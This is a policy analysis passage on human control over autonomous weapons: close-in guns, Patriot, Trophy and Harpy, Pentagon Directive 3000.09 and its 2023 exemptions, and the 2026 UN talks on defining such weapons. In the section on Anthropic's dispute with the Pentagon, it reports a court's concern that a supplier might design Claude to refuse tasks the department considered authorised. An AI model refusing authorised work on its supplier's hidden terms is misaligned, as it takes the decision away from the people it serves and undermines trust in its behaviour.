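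Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty with strict rules on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate under meaningful human control. A British defence minister told Parliament in 2014 that a human authorised every release of weapons, including by Phalanx, although the gun could acquire its own targets. In automatic mode, such authorisation can mean little more than switching the gun on.

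It is harder to show that control declined steadily over time. Brochures describe what a system can do, but the rules that tell crews which mode to use are usually secret. Bode and Watts acknowledge both problems and treat their catalogue as indicative. Their case studies are all failures, so they cannot show how often supervision works. Outsiders do not know for certain which mode the Buk or the Tor was in, though Bode and Watts thought the Tor was probably in manual mode.

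Militaries have also sometimes tightened control. After the 2003 accidents, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the Air Force before engaging. Hawley thought this took Patriot "out of the fight", because permission could not arrive in time to stop a ballistic missile. This suggests that a military can reverse the trend when it has a strong enough reason, but that the weapon can become much less useful as a result.

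Bode developed the theory in a 2023 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. The article contrasts norms that states debate in public with norms that arise as people design weapons, operate them and train crews. The second kind can form without anyone having to defend it. The article still allows that public debate can change practice, so the norm is not a reason to give up on new rules.

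### What supporters of these systems can reply

Supporters can cite the limits that Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015: the systems target objects, defend a ship, vehicle or base, and have an operator watching. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave much the same reasons for its verdict on Phalanx, and the Pentagon's exemption for defensive systems relies on similar conditions. A ship's gun also doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians when its target is a missile.

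The systems have also protected people. The *Stark*'s Phalanx was on standby when the Exocets hit, but in January 2024 the Phalanx on the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. At the speed used above, the missile was six or seven seconds from impact. In Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine threatening missiles, and the Defense Science Board found that the missiles did no damage and killed nobody in the coalition. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success despite the friendly aircraft shot down.

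An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, argues that keeping a human in the loop can sometimes make a system work less well, for example in ship defences that must react at superhuman speed. The *Vincennes* case offers some support for this, since the crew misread data that the ship's Aegis system had correct. But Aegis could not identify an airliner, and a rule to fire at any approaching aircraft would have been no safer.

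Saying that these systems fire only at objects is misleading, because some objects contain people. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, yet two of its eleven engagements hit friendly jets and killed three airmen. A weapon can also save lives without humans controlling it. A government could reasonably accept Phalanx because it works and the alternative is losing the ship, while admitting that its operator often cannot check the target. That would be more candid than calling the arrangement meaningful human control, and would make clear that the acceptance depends on the particular danger and setting.

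### From ships to bases, vehicles and radar-hunting drones

The US Army adapted Phalanx for use on land by mounting it on trailers to protect bases from rockets, artillery and mortar shells. The system, called C-RAM, was in use in Iraq by 2005. Bullets that miss at sea fall into the water, but near a town they could land on houses, so C-RAM uses rounds that destroy themselves in the air.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records a meeting at which an expert described C-RAM's other safeguards. The commander decides when to activate the system and can switch it off. Its computer receives updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to set zones in which the gun may fire. Lawyers review the weapon periodically. When other participants asked whether anyone had time to intervene, they were told that the system ran only for limited periods. The expert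 also said that no harm to civilians had been reported in 11 years. That is encouraging, but the claim came from someone explaining the system, and it depends on people noticing and reporting any harm.

C-RAM still had to react quickly and still targeted incoming weapons, but it no longer operated over empty sea, so its users added precautions. Extending a system to a new setting ought to work this way, with new safeguards for new risks.

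The speed argument also applies to vehicle protection systems, but their crews have almost no time to supervise them. Trophy, which Israel developed for tanks, uses radar to detect approaching rockets and missiles, and fires small metal balls at any that its computer predicts will hit. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 200 metres away may arrive in about a second, so the crew can decide whether to turn Trophy on but cannot veto a shot. The vehicle may also move into a street with soldiers or civilians nearby, so an operator's approval of the location at the start of a journey does not cover every place along the route.

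Loitering munitions differ more from close-in guns. Some lawyers have called close-in guns the first wave of autonomous weapons and the Harpy, Israel's radar-hunting drone, part of the second. Like Phalanx, the Harpy attacks objects, but the radar it targets may have a crew beside it and is not about to hit anyone within seconds.

| Original condition | Phalanx on a ship | C-RAM at a base | Trophy on a vehicle | Harpy |
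|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to react | Yes | Yes | Yes, often about one | No, it can search for hours |
| Fires at incoming weapons | Mostly, but also at aircraft and boats | Yes | Yes | No, it attacks radars |
| Limited area | Around the ship | Set zones around the base | Close to the vehicle, wherever it goes | A wide search area |
| Someone can stop it | Sometimes in time | Sometimes in time | Only by switching it off beforehand | Not after launch |

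The Harpy's autonomy still offers a military advantage. Radar crews may transmit only briefly to avoid attack, so a weapon already overhead is more likely to find them, and an enemy can jam the link to a remote operator. But a commander who cannot confirm a radar's location can usually hold the attack and look again, whereas a ship's crew will probably die if nobody stops an incoming missile.

Many newer loitering munitions have cameras and let an operator choose or reject the target. Bode and Watts followed their air-defence study with one on these weapons. Bode's later policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes them as usually operating with human approval but apparently able to use force without it. The approval step may depend on a software setting or a unit's procedures, which an army can change long after buying the weapon.

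## The Pentagon's autonomy directive: a review with exemptions for familiar systems

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, determines who has to agree before the American military can let a camera-guided drone strike without an operator's approval. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It is an internal order, not a statute, and it bans no type of weapon. Depending on what a weapon does and how the military intends to use it, the weapon either goes through only the ordinary approval process or also needs the consent of three senior officials.

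Both versions of the directive call for weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither contains the phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves every strike, though many people believe the directive requires one. A commander can exercise judgment long before the strike, so an officer who chooses the area, the hour and the type of target, then launches a weapon that finds its own targets, may well satisfy the rule. The directive does not define "appropriate", so the level can differ between a gun at sea and a drone over a town. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, makes a similar correction in its primer on the subject, stating that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

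### The questions an official has to answer

An official first has to establish whether the US Department of Defense directive applies. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. A policy on target selection would have little to regulate in most of these, since an unguided bomb, for example, falls where its crew drops it. That does not explain the exclusion of mines or cyber weapons. Attack software, for example, could pick out computers across a whole network with nobody watching. The 2023 text also excludes systems that are not weapons. A language model that sorts intelligence reports for a planning staff would probably be excluded on that ground, even if the staff used its output to choose targets.

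The official must then decide whether the weapon is autonomous or only semi-autonomous. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A group is one particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

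A semi-autonomous weapon may still search for, track and rank targets by itself, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and home in at the end. Fire-and-forget missiles that lock on only after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the selected targets. Whether such a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on what the crew knew when they fired it. If they fired the same missile into a valley hoping it would find a target there, it would be hard to call it semi-autonomous.

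Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attack and fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and fire only at equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming it.

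All other autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They verify that commanders can exercise judgment over the use of force, and that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commanders intend or, if it cannot, will stop or request more input. The design and the plan for using it must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also look for test plans, safeguards against tampering and hacking, and a preliminary legal review.

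For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the officials want results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training and easily understood controls. Someone must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

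The directive sets no maximum error rate. Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. An outsider would find it hard to predict which weapons would fail this review.

### Three weapons and their routes through the directive

The directive applies to Phalanx, the self-firing ship's gun, because the radar, computer and mount that aim its bullets form a weapon system, even though the bullets themselves are unguided munitions. In automatic mode the gun is autonomous, but it is exempt from the review because it defends a crewed ship under human supervision. Supervision is the weak point because an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let people end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a crew with a few seconds to act may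 not manage that. But the definition refers to how engineers designed the weapon, so the crew's actual chances of stopping it in time don't affect whether it qualifies.

If the Navy had mounted the same gun on a robot boat under the 2012 text, the gun would have needed both approvals, because that text exempted onboard defence only for "manned platforms". Under the 2023 text, the gun is exempt if an operator supervises it and it defends a boat on an operational deployment. The operator may be on a ship beyond the horizon and see only what a radio link carries. If an enemy jams the link, nobody can stop the gun, and the exemption has no rule for that situation. The general design rules may partly cover it, since they require a weapon to break off any engagement that it cannot complete as its operators intended.

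The boat carries the same gun as the ship, which is presumably why the exemption seemed a natural extension. But the main reason for accepting Phalanx was that a crew would die if it reacted too slowly, and a robot boat has no crew. Losing the boat would mean losing money and perhaps failing a mission, while a mistaken shot could still kill the pilot of a friendly aircraft.

A drone that searches an area and attacks any military vehicle it recognises needs both reviews, because it selects from a general class of targets and is used to attack rather than defend. Its makers could avoid the reviews by having an operator pick each vehicle on a screen and leaving out any other mode. If the drone has both modes, the directive's text requires review, although the flow chart in the same document seems to exempt a weapon that the military intends to use only semi-autonomously. Adding the autonomous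 mode in a later update would also require both reviews, as a new design would, because the drone would then count as a modification of a non-autonomous weapon.

| | Ship's gun | Same gun on a robot boat | Drone that hunts vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A crewed ship | An uncrewed boat | Nothing, it attacks |
| Where its supervisor is | On board | At the other end of a radio link | Depends on the design |
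| Senior review under the 2012 text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Senior review under the 2023 text | No | No | Yes |

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

In 2023 the department said the core of the policy had not changed. It attributed the update to advances in technology, a reorganised Pentagon and a different security environment (Army Recognition, *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, 2023). The news site Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flow chart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Comparing the old and new clauses mostly supports this, though several of them moved.

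| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt defensive weapons | Defence of crewed bases and onboard defence of crewed platforms | Also networked defence from elsewhere, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Exempt targets | Any except people | Equipment only |
| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not then select new targets | No separate rule, but a weapon with an intended autonomous mode loses the exemption |
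| Area of operation | Time limits only | Time and geographic limits |
| Changed versions of an approved weapon | New tests, but no express rule on a new senior review | New senior review if the difference is substantial |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot remove the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

The extended exemption loosened the policy most. Removing the rule on lost links probably matters less than it seems, because a weapon meant to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs review anyway.

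The 2023 directive made the waiver easier to request. Under the 2012 text, two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review, which seems to describe a joint request. Now any one of four officials can ask. The deputy secretary can also now waive the legal review that forms part of the senior review. But another part of the directive requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, so a waiver should not let a weapon into service without one.

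The directive was originally set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the US Department of Defense reissued it or certified it as current within five years. A May 2017 amendment, which the department described as administrative, removed this clause, and the 2023 version did not restore it. General Pentagon rules may still call for periodic checks, but the directive itself no longer sets a date by which the department must justify keeping it or let it lapse.

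### When a changed weapon needs a fresh review

Under the 2023 text, a modified version of an approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, the missions, settings and targets it is meant for, or the countermeasures expected from an enemy differ substantially from those of the approved weapon. The difference must also be large enough for the new version "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

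Under that last condition, the wording of the original approval helps determine which later updates need another review. Suppose the officials approve a drone for attacks on tanks in open desert. An update that adds trucks changes the target set, and one that adds villages changes the environment, so either might require another review. If the officials had approved the drone for "military vehicles" in "all terrain", both updates would fall within the existing approval. A service that expects to keep improving a weapon therefore has a reason to ask for the broadest approval it can get. The reviewers could counter this by recording narrow limits.

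The variant test also applies only to weapons that have been through the senior review. An exempt weapon has no approved scope to compare a new version with, so officials must instead decide whether its use still fits the exemption. The oldest and most familiar weapons can therefore change the most before the three officials see them. For example, engineers can rewrite the software of a ship's gun, extend its range and add small boats and drones to its targets without senior review, as long as the gun remains a supervised defence against equipment in sudden or massed attacks.

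Smaller changes still get some review. After the first operational tests, the armed services must retest changed software to confirm that critical safety features still work, and must look for new "operating states", meaning conditions the system could not enter before. Commanders need the senior approvals to modify or use a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. These rules also apply to exempt weapons. They leave the judgment to testers and commanders, who can tell whether a new version works but have less reason to ask whether the military should have it.

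The service that wants the weapon also makes the first judgment on whether it needs senior review. The working group advises on that question when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch complained that the text was unclear about who decides whether a review is necessary.

### What outsiders know of the reviews

In 2019 CRS knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, a finding that Human Rights Watch quoted four years later. People sometimes repeat it as the stronger claim that no weapon had needed the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaign groups that he could not discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have named any reviewed weapon since.

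Several explanations fit this silence. The military may have built nothing outside the exemptions, which cover nearly all the autonomous weapons it was known to operate. Developers may have kept an operator's selection step to avoid the review, in which case the directive influenced designs even though no review took place. Officials may also have approved or waived weapons in secret. A law of December 2023 requires the department to report changes to the directive to Congress's defence committees, and another, a year later, requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public may still learn little, because these reports go to the committees.

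Human Rights Watch sees the secrecy as part of a larger problem. It accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but considered a process inadequate to address the ethical and legal dangers. It wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons outright. The directive, by contrast, binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it or waive the review.

Defenders of the policy reply that critics misunderstand its purpose. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author in 2015, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision and presented the directive as a demanding process that rules no particular weapon in or out. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2022 that many people mistook the 2012 text for a ban. On this view, a clear procedure is safer than a vague taboo because engineers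 learn early what evidence they must produce. An exemption also removes only an extra layer of approval.

The defence is convincing for new designs, because a drone maker can tell from the 2023 text which features lead to a review and what the reviewers will ask. It is weaker for the exemptions, which rest on a belief that supervised defensive weapons are well understood. The Patriot accidents of 2003 put that belief in doubt.

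### The directive in 2026

No revision of the directive appears to have been published in 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, but pressure on it has grown. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In November, Pete Hegseth issued guidance to speed up buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). Many of those weapons would fit the defensive exemption anyway, so the senior review is unlikely to have delayed them.

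Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. By 2 December an internal memo had set deadlines for organising it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A command built around autonomous weapons would presumably want some that no exemption covers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote in July, an early step towards legislation.

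### Anthropic's two limits and the demand for "all lawful uses"

The year's main public dispute over military AI was about whether the supplier of an AI model may set its own limits, a question the directive leaves open. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, since 2024. The company's terms for Pentagon work had always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, which the directive does not cover.

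For a long time the department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth ordered similar wording into all the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

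Anthropic's main reason for the limit on weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limit and could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it existed only in the contract.

Each side appealed to weapons already in service. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine were vital to defending democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary. Anthropic's baseline was thus a weapon with a person still involved in choosing targets. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, spoke publicly about missile defence, including the planned Golden Dome shield, where waiting for a person could mean failing to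 intercept a missile. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. Such a call could last longer than a missile's flight. Anthropic denied wanting to obstruct missile defence and said its proposed wording would have allowed it.

Neither comparison settles the matter. The department already operates weapons that fire by themselves, such as Phalanx and Patriot, and a contract that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" without defining it might seem to cover them. But those weapons use narrow software written to recognise fast objects approaching a ship or base, so their record is no evidence that a general language model can tell a soldier from a farmer. Anthropic's comparison with Ukraine also has a problem, because an operator's approval can become a formality there, as it has in air defence.

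The best argument for the department is that the final say over lawful military operations should belong to a president, whom voters can remove, rather than to a software company's management. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, objected to a supplier's holding a "private veto over lawful operations" after its product had become embedded in military systems. A commander also cannot easily plan an operation around a contract whose terms lawyers may read differently. The directive already gives officials a procedure for deciding whether a weapon is reliable enough.

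Anthropic's best argument is that its limit was about its own product. The company trained Claude and knew its failures, and a maker's warning that a component is unfit for a weapon is the sort of evidence a review needs. "Lawful" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. The directive bans no weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the review it requires, so the clause would have left the decision entirely to the customer. Anthropic also offered to help the department switch to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to control the department's operations.

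### The designation and two court rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the company's undisputed account, but gave it three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to serve national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

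In his memorandum for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He described the model as a black box controlled by a "hostile party". He also complained about the company's conduct in the press and about an executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation.

Judge Rita Lin in California rejected almost all of this on 27 August. The statute Hegseth used there defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the department has it. The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March,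 a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close". Lin noted that the department could still buy its AI from another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way on 25 September in a case about a separate 2018 procurement law. The judges voted two to one to let the department keep Claude out of its systems. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" so that the model would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges had also stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable such models are.

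The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, and the difference between the statutes is only part of the reason. Anthropic cannot alter a model it has delivered, but it trains each replacement, and a company could build a refusal into the next version. The department tests every new model before using it, which reduces this risk, but testers may not think to try the situation in which the model would refuse. The same concern would apply to any AI supplier, however, and if anything, a model's unpredictability is a reason to keep it away from weapons.

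Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described a narrower set of threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the department may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, although the California court has struck down the parallel designation.

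### OpenAI's contract and the department's own policy

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Under the wording OpenAI published, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

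How much the clause prohibits depends on what the policy requires, and Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, not a person's control over each strike. A drone that had passed both senior reviews could hunt vehicles by itself and still comply with the directive, so the clause might not stop OpenAI's models from directing it. An exempt defensive weapon would not need those reviews.

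OpenAI has replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud, which makes it difficult to run them inside a weapon that may lose its connection, such as a drone under jamming. The restriction is less of an obstacle for a command system on land that assigns targets to drones. Amodei dismissed the arrangement's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo. If the contract does preserve the policy of February 2026, it also preserves the exemptions of 2023.

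## The UN talks: whether a definition should cover weapons already in use

The Pentagon's directive binds only the American military. Since 2014, governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty whose protocols already restrict land mines. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the treaty's members, took over the talks in 2017. Like the rest of the CCW, it works by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft, called the "rolling text", after each round of comments. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

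Agreement was difficult partly because many states already own weapons that fire by themselves. In the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' briefing on the talks, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, In den Bosch named the treatment of existing defensive systems as one of the controversial points. A broad definition covers ships' guns and mines, so states that own them may block the text or demand an exemption. A narrow definition avoids that dispute but may cover only weapons that nobody has built, and states would give up very little by banning those.

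The dilemma is less severe if the rules can treat weapons within the description differently. On 31 August Brazil, speaking for about 40 states, supported banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. France's delegate added that the description did not determine which measures should apply. Phalanx could therefore fall under the rules and stay lawful, with conditions on its use. Its owners might still prefer an exemption, because later negotiators can tighten the conditions, as they did for land mines.

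### Where governments and the ICRC drew the line

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that, once someone has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Mines, close-in guns, vehicle protection systems and certain loitering munitions qualify, or have modes that do. A missile that locks on to a target someone has already chosen does not qualify, and neither does software that only helps people decide.

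In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a test for lethal autonomous weapons similar to the ICRC's. As European Security & Defence quotes it, the test covers systems that "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force". It adds "identify" and the reference to lethality, both of which became important in the final negotiations.

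This was a considerable change for Britain. Its older definition required a weapon to understand "higher level intent", so it covered no weapon in service. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised that definition as out of step with those of other governments. The 2023 wording drops the requirement to understand intent and covers a gun that completes the engagement without an operator.

China proposed a narrow definition in a 2018 position paper, which listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage of its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used the same features to describe "unacceptable" systems, and contrasted them with acceptable ones that people can suspend at any time. Few armed forces would want a weapon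 with all five features, so a ban on such weapons would do little to limit militaries. The long-lived anti-personnel mine, an old weapon, is the closest match already in service. It arguably has every feature except learning, since it is lethal, works alone, cannot be switched off and explodes under anyone heavy enough.

Russia defended existing systems more directly in a 2019 working paper. It argued that highly automated weapons already in service should not be treated as a special category that urgently needs limits, because automation helps them strike accurately and comply with the law. Russia's own definition covers fully autonomous unmanned devices "other than ordnance", which excludes mines and missiles. A state could argue that it also excludes loitering munitions.

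### How the wording changed between December 2025 and September 2026

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The adopted version is paragraph 25 of the final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. As quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it covers one or more weapons combined with other technology and "operating together", if the whole "is capable of" performing the same three tasks without help from its operator, and of engaging the target "in a way that results in loss of life".

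The group dropped the verb "identify" from the text in May 2025 and restored it that December, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter. Sari wanted it removed again because identification involves several functions divided between people and machines. For example, people build the target profile before launch, and the weapon later matches what it senses against that profile. The group kept the verb, which helps owners of simple mines because they can argue that a pressure plate registers weight but does not identify anything.

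The chair used the switch from "can" to "is capable of" to settle a dispute about purpose. India had proposed covering only systems "designed to" do these things, and Ireland called a design test another loophole. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded the understanding, a few hours before the report was adopted, that only what a system is capable of doing matters, not its design purpose or primary function. A navy could have said under a purpose test that engineers built Phalanx to stop missiles, but under a capability test it also matters that the gun can hit a crewed aircraft, as one did in the 1996 accident with the *Yuugiri*.

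Delegations argued over the phrase about loss of life into the final week. The December draft included lethality only in the weapon's name and in a clause stating that non-lethal use did not exclude a system from the description. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records that "loss of life" had replaced "death" in that draft. The United States and South Korea wanted lethality in the main sentence too. France replied that the laws of war contain no definition of it, and Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon took a civilian's limb but not their life. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair inserted "with lethal force" on 31 August, explaining that some delegations could not accept the paragraph without it. By Friday the phrase had become "in a way that results in loss of life".

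Under the chair's recorded reading, the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement, so a weapon that can kill is covered even if it has only ever destroyed objects, such as empty radar vans. Coverage is less clear for a system such as Trophy, which fires only at incoming rockets. Its metal balls could kill a soldier standing nearby, but it is unclear whether that counts as engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. A state that wanted its vehicle protection systems left out would probably begin by arguing that it does not.

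The other late change may widen the description. The United States had objected to "functionally integrated", and the chair replaced it with "operating together", which he said had the same meaning. Writing in EJIL: Talk!, Sari disagreed. The old phrase suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, since the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" could describe a looser network, in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and whichever launcher is free fires. The parts that make up the weapon can then vary from one strike to the next.

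States that accept Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must check whether new weapons are lawful. Sari noted that, on the broad reading, these states might have to review sensors and software that nobody would call weapons. Sari was not sure whether the group had intended this.

### When a person has chosen the target

Most modern missiles steer themselves for part of their flight, so states also had to distinguish a weapon that finds its own target from one that flies to a target a person picked. The December draft stated only that a system still fits the description even if a human sets the "parameters of the target(s)". By the summer of 2026, the text had a second sentence, which excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

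Several delegations had concerns about that sentence. Bangladesh wanted the words "group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had chosen each member of the group. Ireland worried that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the farther a weapon travels or the longer it waits. In response, the chair added a reference to "the moment of engagement" to the draft of 31 August, with long-dormant weapons in mind.

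On 4 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the group that he read "specific group of targets" as a grouping that the personnel themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. He said that if they name only a class and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the definition still covers the system. This closely follows the American directive's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. His reading is helpful, but a government could later give a chair's statement in a meeting less weight than the text of the report.

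The table applies three definitions to five systems. The entries for paragraph 25 use the chair's reading.

| System | ICRC | Older British definition | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine with a pressure fuse | Yes | No | Disputed, since a pressure plate may not "identify" a target |
| Phalanx | Yes, in automatic mode | No | Yes, it can hit crewed aircraft and boats without an operator |
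| Radar-hunting Harpy | Yes | No | Yes, the user chooses a class of radar and not a particular one |
| Drone that completes a strike on a target an operator picked | No | No | No, if the operator picked that specific target |
| AI tool that only recommends targets | No | No | Not by itself, but possibly as part of a network with an autonomous weapon |

The Harpy is the clearest case. Its makers and users store the radar signals of enemy air-defence systems in a library and decide how closely a detected signal must match. As Sari describes in the Lieber Institute article, the weapon circles after launch, compares the signals it detects with the library, dives on a match and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided that such radars are lawful targets, but the weapon selects which one to hit.

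The two tests are difficult to combine because the main sentence depends on what a system can do, while the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. If a drone has one mode in which an operator picks the target and another in which it searches for targets itself, the description might cover it only when the second mode is used. A state could then defend buying the drone by describing the first mode. The capability wording is the better safeguard here because it would let reviewers examine the second mode before anyone switches it on.

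### Exemptions left for later, and changes to weapons in service

The group did not exempt defensive weapons from the description, although some states wanted to keep that possibility open. Czechia's delegate warned on 31 August against a text that "could automatically encompass" air and missile defences or vehicle protection systems. These systems react to incoming threats under severe time pressure and, in Czechia's view, protect civilians as well as soldiers. Italy preferred to leave the exclusion of particular weapons to later negotiations.

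A clause in the December draft left room for changes to the description and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". On the day of adoption, Türkiye still said that paragraph 25(c) made the description "without prejudice to future understandings". A later agreement could therefore exempt ships' guns without contradicting the September report. Postponing the question probably made consensus easier, since states that own Phalanx guns could accept a description that covers them for now. Because the question was postponed, paragraph 25 is also weak evidence that states have accepted limits on such guns.

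The December draft had a separate clause on changes to older weapons. Under it, states should review any modification to an existing autonomous weapon that has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. According to a United Nations transcript, Peru's delegate welcomed the provisions on legal reviews, including for modified systems, on 3 September, so some version of the clause remained in the final draft.

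The December clause had a sensible trigger. New software that lets a gun fire at small boats would call for a review even if the gun looks the same, but a new engine normally would not. Owners of old weapons could not rely on an approval given decades earlier. However, the clause did not specify which earlier version to compare an update with, so a series of small updates might never count as significant. It also covered only "existing LAWS", meaning weapons that are already autonomous. It would not cover an update that lets a drone choose its own targets for the first time, so a state would have to rely on the general duty to review new weapons.

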